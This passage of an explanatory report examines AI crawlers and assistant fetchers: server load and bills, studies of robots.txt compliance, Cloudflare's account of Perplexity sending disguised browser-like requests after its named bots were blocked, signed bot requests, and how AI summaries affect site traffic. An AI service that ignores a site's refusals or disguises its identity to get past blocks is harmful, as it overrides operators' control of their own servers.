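Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, as well as its bug tracker and other developer sites. She thought scrapers prefer tools that work on every website to special arrangements with a single one. If she is right, a bulk download of images would have helped researchers and some companies, but much of the load would have remained.

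Faulty caching can also make a site look overwhelmed when its traffic is ordinary. Axelerant's *the caching crisis that was hiding in plain sight for a year* describes a site built with Drupal, a common publishing system. A bug made the site's caches keep a separate copy of each page for every visitor's cookie, the small piece of data a site uses to recognise a browser. Each new visit therefore sent requests to the origin server, even for pages that were the same for everyone. Staff had come to see the load as normal.

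Suppose a bug like this cut the cache hit rate for human readers from 95% to 80% in the example at the start. Requests from people that reach the origin server would rise to 200,000, more than the 180,000 from bots. An operator who looked only at the rising total might blame the bots for load that the site's own bug had caused.

Bots also make unnecessary requests. Wildani and Ahmad say a substantial fraction of requests from popular AI crawlers lead to missing pages or redirects, often because the crawlers handle URLs badly. Petrillo and Müller say several teams in one large company may collect the same data without knowing about each other.

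The number of requests per question also varies widely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, where each question concerned a single page, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers typically sent one request, and xAI's sent six. They cite another study in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. Operators therefore can't use the number of questions an assistant handles to work out how many requests to expect.

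Some fetchers send more requests when a server is already failing. When the researchers' server returned an internal error, OpenAI's fetcher requested the page three to eight times, while Anthropic's requested it once. When a faulty page redirected in an endless loop, xAI's fetcher followed 57 to 77 redirects, while OpenAI's stopped after one request. Anthropic's result in the first case and OpenAI's in the second show that a fetcher can avoid these extra requests and still answer questions.

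No published study measures how much of the load on a typical site comes from the site's own inefficiency and how much from the bots'. The cases above suggest that many operators could reduce the load substantially, but the work takes staff time, and some pages can't be cached. It would also be odd to hold a library or charity fully responsible for not preparing for traffic that didn't come from its readers.

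### Published bills

Few operators have put a price on the load. The clearest figure is the bandwidth bill of more than $5,000 that one faulty crawler ran up at Read the Docs. That is about 7 cents a gigabyte, and at that rate the crawler's worst day cost nearly $700. PatronView's bill reached around $540 a month while bots were scraping it heavily.

Wikimedia hasn't published an equivalent sum. Its technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, said that bots add costs "for servers and humans" and that Wikimedia is "already paying" (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Her claim is credible, given the 50% rise in media bandwidth, but we can't tell from it whether the cost is a large part of Wikimedia's budget.

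Bots can cause a large share of a server's work and still cost the operator little. In the example from the start, bots request 180,000 pages a day from the origin server and cause 78% of the work. If each page takes a fifth of a second of processor time, that adds up to ten hours a day. At an assumed price of 5 cents an hour, the bots cost the operator 50 cents a day, or $15 a month.

If the same 180,000 requests all arrive within one hour, the server has to build 50 pages a second, which keeps ten processors fully busy. A site with only four will slow down or stop. The operator must either rent capacity that sits idle for the other 23 hours or accept the outage. Monthly averages don't show these bursts, which help explain why operators who report outages sometimes have modest hosting bills.

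Staff time may cost more than either. At the University of North Carolina, at least seven people spent almost a week dealing with the first flood of catalogue searches. If they did nothing else for five days, that was 35 working days. At an assumed $300 a day, their time cost $10,500, twice the Read the Docs bill. Outages also harm readers, which hosting bills don't show. Novaknown reports that the limits engineers set during the Wikidata outage also affected legitimate users. When scrapers took the service down in January, an emergency block shut out someone whose program made only two requests an hour.

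These accounts show that a bad week of AI bot traffic can cost a small organisation thousands of dollars or make an important service unusable. But they come from sites with unusually large files, searches that need a lot of computing power, or very heavy scraping, so they can't be scaled up to estimate the cost for the whole web.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from operators who record the processor time and data that each bot uses on the origin server. They could then block named AI bots in randomly chosen weeks and compare bills, outages and speed for readers with the other weeks. The comparison would also capture the load that bots cause indirectly by pushing pages out of the cache, so that readers' requests for those pages reach the origin server. This load appears in ordinary logs as human load.

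A website could measure the load from AI crawlers by blocking them in randomly chosen weeks and comparing its traffic with the other weeks. Read the Docs came closest to this when it blocked AI crawlers and its daily traffic for downloadable files fell by three quarters. A single before-and-after comparison could mislead if a crawler was about to finish anyway, and repeating the test over random weeks would guard against that. Disguised bots would get through even in the weeks with blocking, so the measured difference would be a minimum for the load from all AI bots.

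To find out how common serious costs are, researchers would need to run the same test on a random sample of sites, including ones that have never complained. Content delivery companies are well placed to organise this because they serve millions of sites and can see which requests go to the origin server. They would have to publish results for typical customers as well as the worst affected. Small sites would need help to take part. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that Wikimedia worries many web platforms lack the staff or money even to investigate what agents have done to them.

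The dispute about the Wikidata outage should be easier to settle, because both sides have records. Wikimedia's engineers used the query service's logs to identify the scraper they had missed. OpenAI says it is reviewing 50 petabytes of records of its agents' activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. If the two organisations compared their records of the times and contents of queries from 7 to 11 May, they could find out whether OpenAI's agents sent them and how much of the database's processing time they used.

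## Whether bots identify themselves and follow a site's instructions

A site's instructions to bots work only if someone writes them and the bots' owners choose to follow them. In tests from 2024 and 2025, most large AI companies' training crawlers obeyed a complete ban in robots.txt. Some of the fetchers that now read pages for AI assistants don't check the file.

### Who writes the rules

Many people who object to AI crawling have never told a bot to stay away. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 visual artists. More than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those who hadn't heard of it said they would probably use it. The researchers recruited through artists' networks and asked participants to pass the survey on, so the most worried artists may be overrepresented.

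The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of them on one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit their robots.txt file, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offers a button that disallows ten AI bots, but only 49 of the 293 artists there had switched it on. Carbonmade disallows two AI crawlers for all its customers. The lack of rules against AI crawlers is therefore poor evidence that a site's owner has agreed to crawling.

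Other sites have little reason to object to AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies, as read in October 2026. Only 18 disallowed a training crawler, three disallowed a search crawler, and 467 did not name any AI crawler. These companies want people to find them, unlike the news sites that often disallow AI bots. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers.

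### Training crawlers in 2024 and 2025

To find out which bots obey robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up two small websites. One site's file used an asterisk to disallow all bots, and the other's named each AI bot separately. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven followed the rules, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and took pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once and did not read the file.

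The researchers also asked assistants to open the pages. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read the rules and stopped. But the apps from other developers that users could add to ChatGPT relied on 23 separate fetchers. Only one of these read and followed the rules, and 20 never requested the file. A site operator who traces an unwanted visit to a ChatGPT conversation may therefore be dealing with a small developer, not OpenAI.

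*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found lower average compliance. The researchers changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks. The file first restricted almost nothing, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then to stay out of all but one section of the site, and finally to stay out entirely. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly search crawlers such as Googlebot. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the partial ban and 26% with the complete ban, and the researchers concluded that bots obey stricter rules less often.

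The results for individual AI bots look quite different:

| Bot | 30-second delay | Only one section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
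| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Four of these seven bots obeyed the complete ban perfectly. The overall average is so low partly because it gives more weight to bots that make more requests, and a bot that obeys a ban makes few. Suppose two bots normally fetch 1,000 pages each. After a ban, one obeys and requests only robots.txt, ten times, while the other still fetches 1,000 pages. The average compliance is then about 1%, although half the bots obeyed. The 26% average measures the traffic that still reaches a site after a ban, but it greatly understates how many bots obey.

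The figures for the crawl delay overstate compliance, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to, and the researchers counted a visitor that made only one request as compliant. GPTBot slowed down significantly when asked, but ClaudeBot did not. Anthropic says, however, that it respects Crawl-delay "where appropriate".

The partial ban matters most to an operator who only wants to keep bots away from searches that strain the server, and both OpenAI bots complied poorly with it. Kim and colleagues found that every bot obeyed the robots.txt files on three other sites, but those files barred bots only from an error page and a secure section, which few would have had a reason to visit.

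Applebot ignored the ban in Kim and colleagues' study but obeyed Liu and colleagues' rules. The wording of the files may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues exempted Googlebot by name and used an asterisk to ban most other bots, while Liu and colleagues exempted no bots. A crawler that follows Googlebot's rules when a file doesn't name it would break the ban in Kim and colleagues' files but still obey Liu and colleagues' rules.

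Bots can also miss new rules because they rarely check robots.txt. In the university's logs, fewer than 40% of AI assistants' bots and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week, although under the standard they should normally not rely on a copy more than 24 hours old.

### Assistants' fetchers in late 2026

The best recent evidence on user-triggered fetchers comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested them between September and November 2026. They put the same pages on two servers, one behind Cloudflare and one connected directly to the internet, to check whether Cloudflare affected the results. They asked the developer versions of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models about the pages, and reported Google's separately because its tool often failed to read them. A researcher also typed questions into ten consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

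Each page contained codes that a model could not guess, so a correct code in an answer proved that the service had read the page. Each page's address also carried a tag that the researchers gave to only one service, so they knew which service had caused a request for that address, even if the request was labeled as coming from an ordinary browser.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
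| Name in the request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser |
| Addresses used | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Networks those addresses belong to | 1 | 2 | About 1,260 |
| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requested robots.txt | No | Yes | None that researchers could identify |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers are easy to recognise because they give their own names and come from a few large cloud networks. xAI's fetcher used a new address for almost every request. Of 100 randomly sampled xAI requests, 62 came from internet or phone providers and 38 from hosting companies. Many phone companies also sell hosting, so this doesn't prove that xAI sends requests through people's home connections. But a site operator without the researchers' tags would have little chance of linking the requests to xAI.

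Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their test does not fully support this. The robots.txt files on both servers allowed every bot to fetch every page, so the test could not show whether a fetcher would obey a ban. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, so it would have missed any ban in it. The evidence on xAI is weaker because the researchers couldn't tag requests for robots.txt, and a request from xAI would have looked like one from any browser.

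For 99.9% of the pages it fetched, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. It checked the file for changes every 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule should take effect in about an hour. Because the file disallowed nothing, the test could not show whether the fetcher would have obeyed a ban.

*OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, in Search Engine Journal, summarises TollBit data from real sites for the first half of 2026. TollBit sells publishers tools for charging AI bots. OpenAI's fetch bot, ChatGPT-User, reached disallowed pages on more sites than any other bot of its kind. In the European data, it did so on nearly half of the sites with rules against it.

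Of the ten consumer apps tested, one requested robots.txt, the file that lists a site's rules for bots, before fetching its first page, and five did not. The results for Claude and Meta AI were unclear, and the other two apps did not fetch the test page.

No service followed the Retry-After header by waiting and then retrying. Refusing requests outright worked better. When the server returned status 403 ("forbidden"), OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers stopped after one request, though xAI's still sent several.

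The effects of refusing a fetcher can last longer than the site's operator intended. The researchers made pages return an error, repaired them and asked the AI services again. Anthropic's service kept reporting that the page was broken for as long as they tested, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's service sent no new request for about 25 minutes, and even after fetching the repaired page it often repeated the old error. A site that refuses fetchers during a busy hour may therefore be missing from some answers for much of the day.

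Operators can also use a line called Cache-Control to say how long anyone may keep a copy of a page. To test whether AI services reuse stored copies, Chen and colleagues had one customer ask for a code on a page, then had a second customer ask for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was correct and the server received no new request, the service had used a stored copy. The developer services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared copies between customers in this way, as did the ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps. The researchers found no case of one customer's personalised page reaching another, but OpenAI and xAI reused pages even when the operator had marked them "no-store", an instruction not to keep a copy.

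Anthropic also ignored that instruction until mid-October 2026, when it began fetching the researchers' "no-store" pages afresh for every question. It still reused pages marked "private", which a cache shared between customers is not supposed to store. Anthropic's change needed no new standard, so other companies could presumably do the same. The change also shows that results like these can go out of date within weeks.

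### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI tells operators to use robots.txt to control its training and search crawlers, but says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates its visits. By contrast, Anthropic says that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, follow robots.txt and will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from bots. A separate page covers the browsers that Anthropic runs for Claude to carry out tasks.

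OpenAI's position used to be closer to Anthropic's. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, the company's earlier instructions also applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User. The bot's behaviour seems to have changed too. Cloudflare found in August 2025 that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when a rule disallowed it, as Kim and colleagues had found that spring under a complete ban. By late 2026, it was not requesting the file in Chen and colleagues' tests.

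OpenAI has a reasonable argument, since the 2022 standard is written for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a person requests. The company in effect compares the fetcher to a browser. But Anthropic's fetcher shows that an assistant can check the rules with about one small request an hour to each site it is using. OpenAI does publish ChatGPT-User's name and network addresses, so operators who know how can block it at the server. Most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey could not do this.

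### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its bots to crawl sites that had refused them, a more serious charge than ignoring robots.txt. Some of Cloudflare's customers had disallowed Perplexity's two named bots in robots.txt and blocked them at the server, but found that Perplexity could still describe their pages. Cloudflare got the same result when it tested new websites that it had never made public.

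Cloudflare says that when it blocked Perplexity's named bots, it received requests that identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across its network, it counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. When it blocked the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

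In a statement quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), Perplexity replied that Cloudflare either wanted publicity or had made a basic mistake. It said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Perplexity admitted using BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare blamed on it. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt, but called the practice justified when a bot acts for a person.

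Perplexity may be right about the volume of traffic. Outsiders can't check Cloudflare's count, because Cloudflare says only that it recognised the disguised crawler through machine learning and network signals.

The test on the unpublished websites is much stronger evidence against Perplexity. If Cloudflare describes it accurately, its servers were blocking Perplexity's named bots, so something else must have fetched the pages for Perplexity. Even if BrowserBase fetched them, Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had blocked its bots. Masnick's defence of Perplexity concerned only robots.txt, not changing a bot's name and address after a server has blocked it.

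### Why operators often can't tell who is visiting

Every request to a website comes with a user agent string, which names the program making the request, and a network address. The name is weak evidence because any program can send any user agent string. The address is harder to fake, so companies such as OpenAI publish lists of the addresses their bots use. If a request uses GPTBot's name but comes from an address not on OpenAI's list, the site's operator can treat it as an impostor.

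Some visitors falsely identify themselves as particular bots. Kim and colleagues found 18 bots whose names occasionally appeared on requests from unexpected networks, including 33 of the 9,103 requests that used Googlebot's name. The university in the study was already filtering out suspicious visitors, so other sites may see more impostors.

Published lists of the addresses a company's bots use help protect it from impersonation by other bots. They don't help when a bot claims to be an ordinary browser, because nobody has a list of all the addresses that real people use. Residential proxies make such bots harder to identify by sending their requests through home internet connections. The website's operator can find out which internet provider owns an address, but only the proxy company knows which customer sent the request. Blocking the address achieves little if the next request comes from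 another one, and may shut out the household that uses it.

An operator also can't assume that an unverified bot is fake. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied four weeks of requests to their own website and relied on Cloudflare to identify genuine bots. Cloudflare verified no requests as coming from Perplexity's fetcher. This may be because the fetcher never visited, or because Cloudflare had stopped verifying Perplexity.

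AI agents are even harder to recognise because they use real browsers. *FP-Agent* tested seven of them, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The paper's own method caught all seven from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, and could tell the agents apart. A site using this method would have to record how its human visitors type and scroll too. The method also can't identify simple bots that download pages without typing, scrolling or moving a mouse.

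### Signed requests

Signatures would give honest bots a much better way to prove who they are. Under the proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, a bot's owner keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so the website's operator no longer has to trust the bot's name or keep a list of its addresses.

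OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests in August 2025, according to Cloudflare. Browserbase, the company named in Perplexity's reply, has since worked with Cloudflare on the system, according to its *Showing up on the web with agent identity*. With signatures, a site operator could set a separate speed limit for each company, or admit a company's search crawler and refuse its training crawler. Operators would also know whom to contact about a faulty crawler, as Read the Docs did.

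But a company that wants to hide its crawler can leave its requests unsigned. People's browsers don't sign requests either, so a site can't refuse all unsigned traffic without losing its readers. Signatures would therefore do little to stop the disguised scrapers that overloaded the University of North Carolina's library catalogue.

A signature identifies the operator of the software, who may be working for somebody else. If BrowserBase had signed its requests in 2025, Cloudflare could have separated them from Perplexity's own. But it would not have known which ones BrowserBase sent for Perplexity unless the signed requests also named the customer.

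### Evidence that would settle who sent a request

Chen and colleagues have already shown how to identify which assistant's fetcher sent a request. An operator can create a page, give its address to one assistant and see which requests arrive. The researchers could repeat their study with a robots.txt file that disallows everything, and then with a server that refuses each company's named bot. This would test Anthropic's promise to obey robots.txt, and would show whether any service sends a second, disguised request after a refusal, as Cloudflare says Perplexity did.

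Nobody can make a training crawler visit a site by asking an AI model a question, so site operators would need a slower test. They could put a different harmless code in the copy of a page they send to each suspicious visitor, then later check whether an AI model can repeat any of the codes. A match would show which request supplied the model's copy. But the AI company might have bought that copy from a scraping business, and a model that can't repeat a code may still have trained on the page.

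The best evidence of who was behind past traffic is in the records of the companies that sent it. An auditor could take a sample of the requests that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity and look up each one by time and page in BrowserBase's records, which should show which customer made it. The same check would work for a residential proxy company if it kept such records and let the auditor see them.

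## Whether AI answers and copied listings take visitors away

An AI answer that draws on a website can replace a visit to the site or prompt one. Someone who asks when a museum opens needs only the answer, while someone looking for a good espresso machine may follow a link and buy one. Measuring the overall effect on a site's traffic requires an estimate of how many visitors it would have had without AI answers. Publishers often quote the crawl-to-refer ratio instead, which compares the number of pages an AI company's crawlers request with the number of visitors its services send, but doesn't measure how many visitors the site lost.

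### The crawl-to-refer ratio

Cloudflare has published this ratio for large AI and search companies since July 2025. Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, explain the formula:

crawl-to-refer ratio = pages a company's bots request ÷ pages people open from links in that company's products

Both counts cover only HTML pages, which hold a site's text, and not images or scripts. Cloudflare recognises the bots by their user agent strings and the people by the Referer header, which gives the site where the person clicked the link.

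PatronView's figures show how the formula works. In one week in June 2026, Anthropic's crawler requested 420,680 of its pages and Claude sent it 12 visitors:

420,680 ÷ 12 ≈ 35,057

This matches the 35,000 to 1 ratio that PatronView published. Because the ratio is based on 12 visitors, chance could easily change it. Six more visitors would have lowered it to about 23,400 to 1.

### From 70,900 to 484

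According to Cloudflare's first published figures, for 19 to 26 June 2025, Anthropic crawled 70,900 pages for every visit it referred. The table gives monthly figures from Cloudflare. The 2025 figures come from Rijo's *Explaining crawl-to-referral ratio* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). SEOmator sells search-marketing software.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Perplexity | Google |
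|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 286,930 | 1,217 | 55 | 3.8 |
| July 2025 | 38,065 | 1,091 | 195 | 5.4 |
| January 2026 | 47,778 | 1,308 | 111 | 3.7 |
| May 2026 | 2,873 | 1,065 | 138 | 3.9 |
| July 2026 | 1,913 | 255 | 295 | 3.8 |
| October 2026 (to the 30th) | 484 | 782 | 4,049 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's crawl-to-referral ratio fell by 99% between January and October 2026. SEOmator credits this to Claude sending more visitors, but its own figures also show that ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, fell from 19.5% of crawler traffic in July to 11.8% in October, so lighter crawling probably explains part of the drop. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals.

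The choice of dates makes a large difference. Cloudflare's figure for Anthropic was 2,873 for all of May 2026 but 11,122 for the week beginning 25 May, according to Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026). It was about 4,600 for the 28 days to late June, according to *terms.txt*. PatronView's ratio was three to twelve times as high as the network's, depending on the period used. Figures from one publisher, using one documented method, can differ by a factor of 30, according to Forrester's *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers* (2026).

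PatronView is also an unusual site, with 1.5 million profile pages and only about 500 visitors a day. A crawler that reads every page just once will produce a very high ratio there. The ratio varies by type of site too. In August 2025, Cloudflare found that the companies' ratios were much closer together on news sites than across its whole network.

### Faults in the ratio

Cloudflare counts requests from all of a company's bots together, whatever their purpose. Suppose a company requests 100,000 pages for training and 1,000 for its search index, and sends the site 100 visitors. Its ratio is 1,010 requests per visitor. If the site blocks the training crawler, the ratio drops to 10, although the site gets no more visitors than before. Including training crawlers therefore makes a company's search product seem to send fewer visitors per page crawled than it does.

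The ratio also misses visitors who arrive without a Referer header. Belson and Rhea say that Claude's app doesn't send one, and they believe other companies' apps don't either. *Google AI Mode Sidebar Links Don't Pass Referrers* (Search Engine Roundtable, March 2026) describes the same problem with some links in Google's AI search.

OpenAI's ratio more than doubled in October 2026 largely for this reason. ChatGPT adds a tag to the addresses it links to, so SEOmator could count visits from ChatGPT to its own site even when the header was missing. The header was present on 149 of 274 tagged visits in the week of 13 September, but on only three of 601 in the week of 18 October. Visits from ChatGPT had more than doubled, yet Cloudflare's method would have recorded almost none of them. These figures come from only one site, but ChatGPT's share of referrals across Cloudflare's network collapsed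 in the same weeks.

A more basic fault is that the ratio counts only the visitors who came, so it can't measure how many stayed away. A company could crawl a million pages and send nobody, yet the site would lose no readers if nobody used the company's product to look for that information. Google has one of the lowest ratios, but it can do the most damage by sending fewer people. In October it sent 91% of the referrals that Cloudflare counted, compared with 0.40% from Claude and 0.17% from ChatGPT. If Google's referrals fell by 1%, websites would lose more visits than Cloudflare counted from those two assistants together.

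### Wikipedia and Google's AI summaries

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews for all US users, putting summaries above the ordinary search results. Publishers said the summaries would keep readers from visiting their sites, while Google said they would help people find useful pages.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tested whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to Wikipedia, which publishes how many visits each article receives from search engines. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries where Google did not show the summaries by default until 2025. The researchers matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 531,000 with their French versions. They then compared search traffic from December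 2023 to April 2024 with search traffic from May to December 2024.

The average monthly search visits per article show how the comparison works:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Search visits fell in both languages, so the summaries did not cause most of the English decline. If English had followed German, it would have kept 89.2% of its visits. It kept 84.3%, which is about 5.5% fewer visits (84.3 ÷ 89.2 = 0.945). The researchers' statistical model gives a loss of 5.45% compared with German and 4.82% compared with French. They estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

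This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the summaries the two languages would have changed by the same proportion. Anything else that affected English readers more after May 2024, such as a faster move to ChatGPT, would look like an effect of the summaries. The researchers found a modest margin for such differences. The result holds if the later difference in trends is at most 40% of the largest difference before May for German, or 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese gave a much larger loss of 16.5%, but it covers fewer months, and the researchers use it only to support the direction of the effect.

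The estimate is also an average that includes many people who never saw a summary. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13%. The American drop was probably smaller, because Google extended the summaries to other countries during the period.

The German figures show why simple before-and-after claims can mislead. In July 2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that human traffic had fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some heavily crawled categories. They work for Cloudflare, which sells bot controls, and they offer no comparison with similar sites that AI didn't affect. A similar calculation for English Wikipedia would have put the loss from Google's summaries at 15.7%, about three times the researchers' estimate.

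### Clicks with and without a summary

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches. According to *terms.txt*, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of results pages with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without one.

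These figures don't prove that the summaries reduced clicks. Google may show summaries mostly for questions with short answers, which people often get from the results page anyway. Pew also reran the searches later to determine which had summaries, so it may have misclassified some.

A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, registered a plan to give people a browser extension that would hide Google's summaries from a randomly chosen group, so the two groups should have asked similar questions. The experiment followed 1,065 desktop users, and where a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%, while clicks on advertisements stayed about the same.

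The drop of nearly 40% is compatible with Wikipedia's 5%. Audits that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found summaries on about 18% of Google searches. If those searches would otherwise have produced clicks at the same rate as the rest, losing 39.8% of their clicks would reduce total clicks by about 7%. A site's loss depends on how many of its readers ask questions that Google answers with a summary. A site that mostly explains facts will probably lose more than one where people log in to do something.

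Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also estimate what such a loss would cost a publisher that sells advertising. They assume $9 to $31 of revenue per thousand page views, so 100 million lost visits would cost roughly $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but the volunteers who write it may be less motivated if fewer people read it.

### When people start using ChatGPT

An assistant can also take visitors from a site by replacing the search engine that used to send them. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analyzed browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They found that 31.1% of Google searches led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it during the ten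 months.

The two percentages measure different activities. A ChatGPT session can be a long conversation about a poem or a spreadsheet, for which the person would never have visited a website. The researchers therefore also tracked people's ordinary searches. Households that started using ChatGPT searched slightly more at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average, compared with households that hadn't started yet.

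Suppose 31 of a household's 100 searches used to lead to a website visit. If the household now makes 39 fewer searches, and the missing ones were typical, websites lose about 12 visits. At the rate ChatGPT sessions lead to visits, the household would need about 225 sessions to replace them. The real loss may be smaller, because people probably give up searches with quick answers first, and those were less likely to lead to a visit.

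Households also choose when to start using ChatGPT, perhaps because their work or interests have changed. Shi and colleagues got a better test when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account in February 2025. They compared existing ChatGPT users who gained the feature with people who had used Google's Gemini, and found no detectable change in ordinary searches overall. Searches fell by 35.8% in households that had searched relatively little before, but the estimate for heavier searchers was too imprecise to show a change. These results are weaker evidence of a general loss of search visits than the 39% figure.

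Small sites may be more exposed than large ones. UCLA Anderson Review describes another study of people who adopted chatbots. Traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, while visits to about 4.5 million mostly small sites, which together made up the bottom quarter of web traffic, fell by 41.8%. The study doesn't show how much of that loss fell on sites whose pages the chatbots used.

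### ChatGPT's fetches and the visits that follow

When ChatGPT fetches a page to answer a question, the site's operator can at least check whether readers follow the link to the site. Watanabe and Nakayashiki did this on their own site, Glasp, which has a page for each of many YouTube videos. Only some of these pages include an article based on the video. From 27 October to 23 November 2026, they counted ChatGPT's fetches and the visits from its links. They recognised visitors by ChatGPT's tag as well as the Referer header, so they could still identify them despite the October change.

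The site received one visit from ChatGPT for every 1.24 fetches. Across Cloudflare's network, OpenAI made hundreds of requests for each visit it sent, but that figure also included crawling for training and search. For this site, the fetches that answer people's questions seem to bring far more visits per request than OpenAI's crawling does overall.

The 0.81 figure isn't the chance that a fetch leads to a visit, because only about a third of the visits from assistants went to pages that an assistant had fetched during the four weeks. ChatGPT can link to a page without fetching it at that moment. Counting only the fetched pages gives roughly one visit for every four fetches. The count also leaves out people whom the site's bot defences stopped, and the researchers may have lost some records from the first three days.

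Among the pages that ChatGPT fetched, those with an article received 2.43 times as many visits as those without one, after adjusting for earlier fetches and the age of the video. We might expect fewer visits if a full article usually told ChatGPT's users everything they needed, so the result suggests that good material can bring readers even when an assistant has read it first. However, Glasp had written articles mainly for pages already in demand, which could explain much of the difference. The study also can't show how many more people would have come if ChatGPT had not answered their questions.

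### Sites that gain visitors or buyers

Earlier research on news aggregators mostly found that they help publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise two cases in which other publishers' traffic fell after Google News removed Associated Press stories, and Spanish publishers lost visitors after Google News closed in Spain. An aggregator shows a headline and perhaps a sentence, so a reader who wants the story has to click. An AI summary may leave the reader with no reason to click, which limits how far these results apply to AI answers.

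Some sites gain even from AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study which found that Reddit, a discussion site, had more comments and commenters after exposure to Google's summaries. The summaries cite and link to Reddit very often, although it doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary search results. Wikipedia already ranked highly, so extra links could help it less, and it had more visits to lose.

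Shops have another advantage, because an assistant's answer can't replace the product. Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *Frontiers*, examined sales at 973 online shops from August 2024 to July 2025. Visitors from ChatGPT made more than 50,000 purchases, worth about $7 million. They were more likely to buy than visitors from paid social media ads, but less likely than visitors from any other source. Visitors from ordinary search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, though that difference disappeared in several of the researchers' checks.

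Seven million dollars is only about $7,200 per shop and 0.03% of the shops' total revenue of $20.6 billion. The researchers credited each sale to the last link the customer followed, so they missed people who discovered a shop through ChatGPT and later went to it directly. They also couldn't tell how many buyers would have found the shop without ChatGPT.

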